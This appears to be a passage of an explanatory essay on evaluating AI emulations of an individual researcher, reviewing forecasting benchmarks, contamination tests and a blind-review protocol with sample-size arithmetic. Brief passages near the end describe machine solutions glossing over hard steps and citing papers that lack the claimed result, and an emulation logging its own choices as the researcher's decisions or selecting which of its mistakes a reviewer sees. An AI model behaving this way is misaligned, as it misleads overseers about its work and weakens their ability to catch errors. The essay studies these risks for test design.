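Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, built a benchmark called IdeaForecastBench from about 43,000 machine-learning papers on 52 overlapping topics, such as medical imaging. They set twelve monthly cutoffs for each topic, from July 2024 to June 2025, for a total of 624 episodes. In each episode, a model read papers on the topic from before the cutoff and proposed five research ideas, which Li and colleagues compared with papers from the following four months.

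For each idea, software found the ten later papers closest in meaning. GPT-4.1-mini gave each paper three scores from 0 to 3, for how well it matched the idea's problem, method and specific novelty. A paper counted as a match if its problem and method scores totaled at least 5 and its specific novelty score was at least 2. The hit rate is the share of episodes in which at least one of the five ideas matched a paper.

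The models worked from either up to 20 recent abstracts or a one-paragraph summary of up to 60 recent papers. GPT-4.1-mini also rated a sample of 832 ideas for vagueness on a scale from 0 to 12, without seeing any later papers.

| Model | Hit rate, abstracts | Hit rate, summary | Vagueness, abstracts | Vagueness, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | 0.756 | 1.08 | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.949 | 3.87 | 6.58 |
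| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.615 | 0.954 | 3.48 | 6.48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.226 | 0.532 | not rated | not rated |

Qwen2.5, a small model, may have reached a hit rate of 0.949 partly because its ideas were vaguer than GPT-4.1's. Vague ideas are easier to match, and the vaguest group matched a later paper 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the most precise group. Summaries also made the ideas of all three rated models vaguer, so some of the rise from 0.571 to 0.949 may come from looser wording. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from vagueness, and they warn against treating hits as precise predictions.

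The scores also depend on the judge and the threshold. When Li and colleagues required the top score for specific novelty, Qwen3.5-9B's hit rate with summaries fell from 0.532 to 0.050. With Qwen3.5-9B itself as the judge, the same requirement lowered it from 0.498 to 0.191. People find the matching hard too, as eight annotators in an earlier version of the study hardly agreed on which papers matched which ideas (kappa was 0.135).

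The number of papers matters most for an emulation. Each episode had an average of 313 later papers that an idea could match. Roe might write three papers a year, so the same five ideas would usually match none of them.

### How much help does a forecast need?

Other tests give the model information about the work it has to predict. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on proposals built from 2024 conference papers. They scored each new proposal by its similarity to the closest of the 2025 papers. Training raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 63.0 to 69.7. In a blind comparison of 60 pairs, graduate students preferred the model's proposal in 25, preferred the one derived from a real paper in 25, and called 10 ties.

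However, each prompt included a research question taken from one of the 2025 papers. Without extra training, the model scored 62.6 when given only the question and 51.3 when given only the earlier papers. So most of the useful information was in the question, which an emulated Roe would have to choose herself.

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, used a version of Twenty Questions to measure how much help a model needs to reach a hidden paper's idea. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the paper and assigns a probability to each answer in advance. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the right answers. An answer with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so an answer the model thought 30% likely counts as 1.74 bits. The game ends when the model proposes an idea that a judge accepts as essentially the paper's.

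If guiding a model to an idea takes K bits in total, the chance that the model would have reached it without help is at least 2^−K. Wen and colleagues tried this on 87 prominent deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 needed the fewest bits of any single model, with a median of 69.9. Choosing at random among Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra reduced the median to 55.8 bits, which means the chance is at least about one in 60 quadrillion. The real chance may be much higher, because a model could reach the same idea by many other routes. Wen and colleagues also point out that a model can have good ideas of its own even if guiding it to one particular paper takes many bits.

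This method could measure what a record adds, though nobody appears to have used it that way. A tester could have the same model play the game for Roe's next paper, once with her earlier papers and once without. If the record cut the total from 70 bits to 60, it would have supplied about 10 bits of information about her next step. If a colleague's papers supplied 8 of those bits, only 2 would be specific to Roe.

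### Has the model already read the answers?

A tester can check whether a model is remembering the later papers by comparing its scores on papers from before and after its training ended. GPT-4.1 had a hit rate of 0.744 in episodes whose papers might have been in its training data and 0.728 in later ones. Li and colleagues don't take this small difference as proof that memory had no effect, because the two groups of episodes also differed in how many papers they contained.

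*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the comparison can be. Eleven models predicted which award tier a conference paper would reach, and seven did better on the newer papers, including GPT-5.2, whose score rose from 3.5% to 28.7%. Memory of the older papers cannot explain that, so the two sets of papers probably differed in difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 47.2% to 29.5%, which could be due to memory or to the same difference in difficulty.

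Asking a model whether it remembers a paper is also an unreliable test. In an informal 2026 experiment, seven models read the headline finding of each of four AI safety papers and guessed the follow-up experiments, with up to 64 guesses per attempt. Together they found all eight of one paper's hidden results but only two of another's seven. Two models claimed to recognise one of the papers, so the experimenter treated their results on it as contaminated. A commenter pointed out that one of the two, Claude Haiku 4.5, was released about two months before that paper.

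The experimenter next checked whether the models could name a paper's authors from its title. Three models named four of one paper's five authors, apparently because most of the team had written a well-known earlier paper on the subject. A model that has read Roe's earlier work could similarly guess that she wrote a paper it has never seen. The commenter suggested asking for as many details of the paper as possible, then comparing the answers with those of a model too old to have read it. The older model's answers would show how much a model can get right by guessing.

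The safest method is to make the forecast before the later papers exist. Li and colleagues recommend storing the model, prompts, earlier papers and forecasts with a timestamp, then waiting. Storing the earlier papers matters because authors revise their abstracts, so a database sorted by first submission date may contain wording from after the cutoff.

### Tests on one named researcher

In a few published tests, models try to predict an individual's later work. In the *MirrorMind* test, a model picked each scientist's next paper from ten candidates. Ye and colleagues set a similar task using professors' publications from 2021 to 2024. Models had to predict each professor's field in 2025, or pick out the professor's 2025 paper from a set with authors' names removed.

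Models averaged close to zero accuracy on these tasks when they answered from the prompt alone, and about two-thirds when they could search the professors' earlier publications, so a record helps a model recognise later work. The near-zero figure is lower than guessing would give on a question with five options, so it may reflect missing or badly formed answers. Ye and colleagues did not report how well a colleague of the professor would have done, and the task may be easy if the other papers come from different fields.

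*MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) tested a system that used a researcher's papers from before a cutoff to rank 2.33 million earlier works by how likely they were to shape that researcher's next paper. The system did better with the researcher's own history than with the histories of people who worked on similar topics, so the record did contain something specific to the researcher. But it did worse on works the researcher had never cited before. Adding the next paper's title improved the ranking, and adding its abstract improved it further.

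The citations in a paper don't always show what inspired it, so Pandey and colleagues also asked authors which works had shaped their papers and collected 1,633 usable cases. A tester could ask Roe the same question after each new paper.

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an author's record helps a model predict a new paper when the model already has strong hints. The study gave GPT-5 the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that most influenced a new AI paper, and asked it to write that paper's title and abstract. A language model scored the result from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real ones. GPT-5 averaged 5.64 with the influential works alone, and 5.72 when it also saw earlier papers by the new paper's authors. One of the influential works, chosen at random and scored as if it were the prediction, averaged 4.31.

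The extra 0.08 points is small, though Ajith and colleagues consider it reliable. The papers averaged about five authors, so the records described teams. The influential works also show much about what the team chose to do, which leaves less for the authors' records to add.

Even the best methods did badly when the model had to find those influential works itself, knowing only who the authors were. For each paper, Ajith and colleagues checked as many of the top predictions as the paper had influential works, such as the top three for a paper with three. Averaged over papers, the best methods got 6% to 7% of these predictions right.

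None of these tests compared a model's forecast of one person's next projects, made without hints, with a forecast by someone who knows that person.

### A holdout for Roe

To run that comparison on Roe, a tester could store her record and the model today and collect her papers over the next 18 months. It would be quicker to use a model whose training ended before some of her existing papers came out, but that model may be weaker than current ones. Either way, a paper that appears in January may describe a project she chose a year earlier and may have mentioned in a talk or a job advertisement. So the tester should search for such hints and perhaps ignore papers from the first few months.

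Before an 18-month test period, somebody who doesn't know Roe's plans writes 50 short descriptions of projects she might do, plus a "something else" option. Three forecasters each divide 100% probability among the options: her emulation, a close co-author, and the same model with no information about her, which stands in for the field. After the period ends, judges who haven't seen the forecasts match each of her papers to a description. The fixed list stops vague forecasts from doing well, because a forecaster who spreads the probability over 40 projects puts little on any one of them.

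Suppose Roe publishes three papers. For each paper, the table shows the probability each forecaster gave to the matching project and the resulting score in bits. A lower total is better.

| Roe's paper | Field | Co-author | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another test for reward hacking | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| Small comparison of a deception detector with tests of behaviour | 1/32 (5 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
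| Large audit of commercial models | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/64 (6 bits) |
| Total | 12 bits | 7 bits | 9 bits |

The emulation gets credit only for the margin by which it beats both the field and the co-author. Here it beats the field by 3 bits but loses to the co-author by 2, so it gets no credit. A tester who compared it only with the field would have called it a success.

The emulation did beat both on the detector paper, the only one on a problem Roe had never worked on. Users would care about that result most, so the tester should decide in advance to score new topics separately. But a 1-bit lead means only that the emulation gave the project twice the probability the co-author did, and on a single paper that could easily be luck.

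One researcher does not publish enough to settle the question. Suppose an emulation leads the co-author by an average of half a bit per paper, with a standard deviation of 2 bits between papers. The tester would need 64 papers to reduce the standard error to a quarter of a bit, because (2/0.25)² = 64. At three papers a year, Roe would take about 21 years to write that many. Twenty-two researchers could do it in one year at the same rate, but the result would describe a method of building emulations rather than the emulation of Roe.

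The co-author may also have an advantage unrelated to understanding Roe's judgment, such as having read her grant application. The tester can ask the co-author to mark any project they have heard about and score those separately. But for a user who wants to know what Roe will do next, the co-author's inside knowledge is a fair advantage, because the user could ask the co-author.

### What does a miss mean?

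The emulation gave the audit a probability of 1/64. Perhaps it was a poor model of Roe. Or perhaps a funder offered money for audits in March, a new collaborator had access to the commercial models, and a scandal in the news made the subject urgent. In that case, even a perfectly faithful emulation would have missed the audit, because none of this had happened when it made its forecast. Ajith and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out conferences, grants and institutions, all of which influence what scientists do.

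A tester could distinguish these cases by having Roe make her own forecast on the day of the cutoff. If she also gives the audit 1/64, the miss is little evidence against the emulation. If she gives it 1/4, she knew something that the emulation did not. That could still be a plan missing from her record, so the tester would have to ask her why she gave it 1/4.

The tester can also tell every forecaster about the new circumstances and ask again, for example by showing them the funder's announcement as it stood in March and asking what Roe would propose. This comes closer to testing her judgment, because the answer no longer depends on circumstances the forecasters don't know about. But the announcement narrows the choice. If it asks for audits of commercial models, anyone could guess that she would propose one. The research questions in Wang and colleagues' prompts had the same effect.

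A shallow emulation can also succeed if the author is predictable. If Roe published a new test for reward hacking every year, a rule that always predicted another one would forecast her papers well without capturing anything about how she thinks. Habits strongly predict some parts of a career. When Ajith and colleagues ranked possible collaborators on a paper by how often they had worked with its first author, 28% of the top names were correct, compared with 34% for their best method.

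Comparing an emulation with a co-author prevents a shallow emulation from getting credit for predicting more of the same, since the co-author would predict that too. But when a researcher stays on the same subject, the comparison leaves even a good emulation almost no room to do better. Researchers who changed subject after the cutoff are therefore the most informative to test. The test also has to include some who kept the same subject, just as a test of Roe's dissents needs questions on which she agrees with her field.

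## What does blind review by the living original show?

A forecast of Roe's papers takes years to score, and she may never publish on the problems that users bring to her emulation. But she is alive, so a tester can give her and the emulation the same new problems and ask her which answers she would have given. A commenter on Project MIRI as a Service proposed roughly this, with researchers comparing a replica's answers with their own and rating how good a substitute it was. Nobody seems to have published a version of this test where the researcher didn't know who wrote each answer. In the Dennett experiment, people other than Dennett judged the answers.

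### Originals who knew what they were judging

In 2023, a group of bioethicists fine-tuned GPT-3 on the papers of three of its members, making one model for each person and a fourth for all three. The models, called AUTOGENs, drafted introductions from a title and an abstract. In a later reply to critics, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, the group says it "informally evaluated" the drafts and found them better than ordinary GPT-3's. Versions built on GPT-3.5 kept to the right format more often and stayed coherent for longer. The judges had written the training papers and built the models, so the comparison is weak evidence about style. It is almost no evidence about research judgment, because a title and abstract already contain the paper's idea.

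The reply ends with a sentence that an AUTOGEN wrote and that the group endorses. It recommends co-creating with the technology rather than trying to restrict it. An ordinary chatbot that had read the article might have ended the reply the same way, since the whole article had argued for co-creation.

A judge's standards can also change. *Making of #IAN* describes fine-tuning GPT-J, an openly available model, on about 50 megabytes of the author's own messages and notes. The model's answers varied a lot, so he often ran a prompt several times and kept the best result. He jokes that he could also improve its performance by changing what he considers good output. When the model connected political polarisation with an idea of the economist Tyler Cowen's, he found the link promising but couldn't remember making it. A reviewer who asked only whether the output was good would have counted the link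 in the model's favour.

The most careful review by originals was of papers written by AI agents, not emulations. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took one research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and GPUs for experiments. One question was whether developers can control a model's persona by adjusting separate traits in its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

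Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One reviewer, David Africa, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. If the reviewers had seen only the opening plans, they might have concluded that the agents thought like them. A test of Roe's emulation should therefore include the middle of a project, for example by describing a failed pilot and asking what to do next.

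The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question by a particular method. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that either fact could have biased the grades, but think the papers were too poor for this to change the verdict. AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms, which is some support for the verdict. But they mostly rejected everything they saw, so their agreement doesn't show that they can recognise good work.

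### A blind protocol

For Roe, a tester could proceed as follows.

1. Somebody else writes 250 problems on subjects missing from her record. Roe doesn't discuss them with colleagues or with any AI system that might store the conversation.
2. Roe answers 200 of the problems in writing, with her main reason, and the tester seals her answers before anyone runs the emulation. She doesn't look at the other 50.
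3. The emulation answers all 250. So do the same model with no information about Roe, as the field baseline, and an able colleague. Each gets one attempt per problem, because anyone who picks the best of ten attempts adds their own judgment.
4. An editor rewrites every piece, including Roe's, in the same neutral prose.
5. Six weeks after her last answer, Roe judges the pieces one at a time in random order. She answers yes or no to "I would have said this", "I now agree with this" and "this is sound". The tester then puts her own answer beside the emulation's and asks her to pick hers.
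6. A few weeks later, she judges 200 of the pieces again, to show how steady her ratings are.

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, is a precedent for several of these steps. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026, *First Proof*) kept their answers to the first batch of problems encrypted while other people tried the questions. For the second batch (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*), the contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with AI systems outside a controlled setting that stored no data. The organisers gave the machine solutions random animal names before about 30 expert referees graded them.

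That batch also shows why the editor has to change more than the tone. Several machine solutions to one geometry problem copied phrasing from the contributor's earlier paper, sometimes line by line, including its invented terms and the labels B, T, D and H. If Roe's emulation did this, she might recognise her own vocabulary and wrongly take that as a sign that it shares her judgment.

Telling a model not to copy helps in some cases. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, prompts with this instruction reduced GPT 5.2 Pro's exact sentence matches from 13 to 1 and Grok 4.1's from 38 to 2, but hardly changed Gemini 3 Pro's copying. The tester should therefore run a text-overlap program before Roe reads anything, and compare the result with the overlap among her own papers, since everyone repeats themselves a little. On a scale from 0 to 1, human authors' texts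 overlapped with their other texts by 0.33 on average.

The tester should also check that the blinding worked. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can identify a human or AI author from a single text. The tester could ask such a model to guess the source of each rewritten piece, and return the pieces to the editor if the model succeeds.

Roe may also notice clues that a machine wrote a piece. According to earlier work cited in *Represented but misread* (2026), people tend to judge authorship by unreliable signs, such as references to personal experience, and only those who often write with language models seem to detect machine text reliably. As an alignment researcher, Roe may well be one of them. At the end, the tester can ask her which pieces she thinks a machine wrote and compare her guesses with chance.

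### Why she answers three questions

In *First Proof Second Batch*, one system solved a problem about random processes using a different method from the contributors', and its solution impressed the referees. Roe could call an answer like that sound without claiming that she would have given it, and a single overall rating would hide the difference between those two judgments.

Suppose Roe's yes rates on the 200 problems she answered were these:

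| Source of the piece | "I would have said this" | "I now agree with this" | "This is sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe, six weeks earlier | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| Emulation | 62% | 80% | 85% |
| Colleague | 60% | 71% | 87% |
| Same model, no information about Roe | 55% | 77% | 84% |

Roe disowns 22% of her own answers, so the ceiling for "I would have said this" is 78%. The emulation scores 62% on that question and the colleague 60%, so the emulation closes only about a ninth of the gap between the colleague and Roe. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the emulation's 2-point lead over the colleague could be due to chance. The emulation almost matches Roe on agreement and soundness, but so does a model with no information about her.

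### The cost in judgments and hours

The paired choice needs a large sample too. Suppose Roe can pick out her own answer 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A test that detects this 80% of the time, and gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when she is really guessing, needs this many pairs:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

Here 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, 0.84 sets the chance of detection, and 0.1 is the difference between 60% and 50%. With only 50 pairs, the test would miss the difference about three times in four, and a developer could wrongly announce that Roe couldn't tell herself from her emulation.

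To support that announcement, the tester has to show that her recognition rate is within a stated distance of chance. Ruling out both 40% and 60%, if she really is guessing, takes about as many pairs:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 214

Narrowing the range to 5 points either side of chance would take about 860.

The table estimates how long the protocol would take Roe, assuming 15 minutes to write a paragraph and 3 minutes to judge one, or a week to do a project and a day to judge one.

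| Roe's work | Paragraph answers | Week-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Answering 200 problems | 50 hours | 8,000 hours |
| Judging 950 pieces | 48 hours | 7,600 hours |
| Picking her own from 200 pairs | 7 hours | 200 hours |
| Judging 200 pieces again | 10 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Total | 115 hours | 17,400 hours |

The paragraph version would take a senior researcher about three working weeks, which is a lot to ask but possible. The project version would take nearly nine years. With only ten projects, the tester would have an 80% chance of detecting that Roe recognizes her own work only if she could pick it out about 92% of the time.

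A less time-consuming option for long projects is to let the emulation run them and ask Roe about decisions along the way. She reads the situation the emulation has reached and writes down her own choice before seeing what it did. But decisions from the same run are correlated. If the correlation is 0.2 and each run supplies 20 decisions, the tester needs 4.8 times as many (1 + 19 × 0.2), so matching 200 independent judgments takes 960 decisions from 48 runs. At ten minutes per decision, that would take Roe 160 hours. This method tests whether she agrees with the emulation's choices in the situations it reaches, but not whether she would have got into those situations herself.

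### How the original can misjudge

Roe may recognise an answer because she remembers writing it. After six weeks and 200 problems, she should remember most of them only vaguely, but she will probably remember her most unusual answers, which are also the ones that best distinguish her from her field. She can mark any answer she remembers, and the tester can score those separately. A longer wait would weaken her memory further but give her more time to change her mind.

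Writing an answer may also commit her to it, so that she judges the alternatives more harshly. If she accepts a much larger share of the emulation's pieces on the 50 problems she didn't answer than on the 200 she did, answering first has affected her ratings.

She may also claim an answer as her own because it shows her at her best. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that simulated survey respondents appeared more rational and knowledgeable than the people they copied. Roe might easily accept an emulation that never forgets a control experiment as herself.

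Her sealed answers help interpret her blind reviews. Suppose the emulation's piece contradicts her sealed answer on 70 of the 200 problems, and she says "I would have said this" about 28 of those 70 pieces. If she says the same about a similar share of the colleague's pieces that contradict her sealed answers, she is probably just generous. If the share is much lower for the colleague, either she likes the emulation's version of herself, or the emulation has reproduced her usual view on problems where her sealed answer was a lapse. Her rating of the sealed answer can help distinguish these explanations, since she should disown a lapse when she rereads it.

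People will also defend choices they never made. In choice-blindness experiments, psychologists secretly replace the option a person picked with one they rejected. Many people don't notice the swap and explain why they prefer the option they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a version with text, in which 50 online participants compared pairs of responses and wrote their reasons. On some trials, the experimenters presented the rejected response as the participant's choice.

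A researcher probably cares more about her own proposals than paid participants do about strangers' text, so the effect may be weaker for Roe. Still, the tester shouldn't tell her a piece is hers before she rates it. The same risk arises in ordinary use, when an emulation records its own choices as Roe's decisions in its notes and somebody asks her to confirm them. It is safer to ask what she would choose before showing her the note.

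The reviewer may also approve a conclusion without checking how the emulation reached it, which is harder to prevent. Abouzaid and colleagues report that machine solutions often covered routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. After reading many correct routine steps, a tired reviewer may trust a hard one without checking it.

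The tester can plant a known error in 20 extra pieces and count how many of them Roe judges to be sound. If she passes 12, her verdict on soundness mostly means that the writing looks competent. Other specialists should judge soundness too, because one reviewer's opinion is noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

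The tester should also record how long Roe spends on each piece. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the design of First Proof's third batch makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. An emulation whose mistakes take an afternoon to find burdens her more than one whose mistakes are obvious.

### When the original can't be the judge

If Roe had died, nobody could answer "I now agree with this" for her. Close colleagues could judge whether she would have said something, and private notebooks left out of the emulation could replace some of the sealed answers, but only for problems she happened to write about.

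A living original's views change after the record ends. If the record stops in 2023, the emulation may faithfully give the answer Roe would have given then, and she may reject it in 2026. Asking her to judge as her earlier self relies on her memory of opinions she has since abandoned, so dated notes from 2023 are a better comparison.

The emulation can also change the original. If she works with it every day for a year and her ratings of it rise, either may have become more like the other. The tester can look for changes in her by comparing her new answers with ones she sealed before she started using it.

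Some work is also too long or too advanced for Roe to judge. First Proof limited its contributors' proofs to 8 pages and the machine solutions to 12, and it still brought in referees for a two-day meeting to grade 39 solutions. An emulation that runs for months would produce far more than she could read. If its argument depends on mathematics she doesn't know, she can't tell whether it is sound or whether she would have made it. Carlsmith wanted a trustworthy copy of Bob for this kind of work.

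Reading a sample of the decisions gives only limited protection. If one wrong decision among 1,000 ruins a project, a random sample of 100 has a one-in-ten chance of including it. Roe could instead read the decisions that commit the most time or rule out the most alternatives, but somebody has to identify them. If the emulation selects them, it also chooses which of its mistakes she can see.
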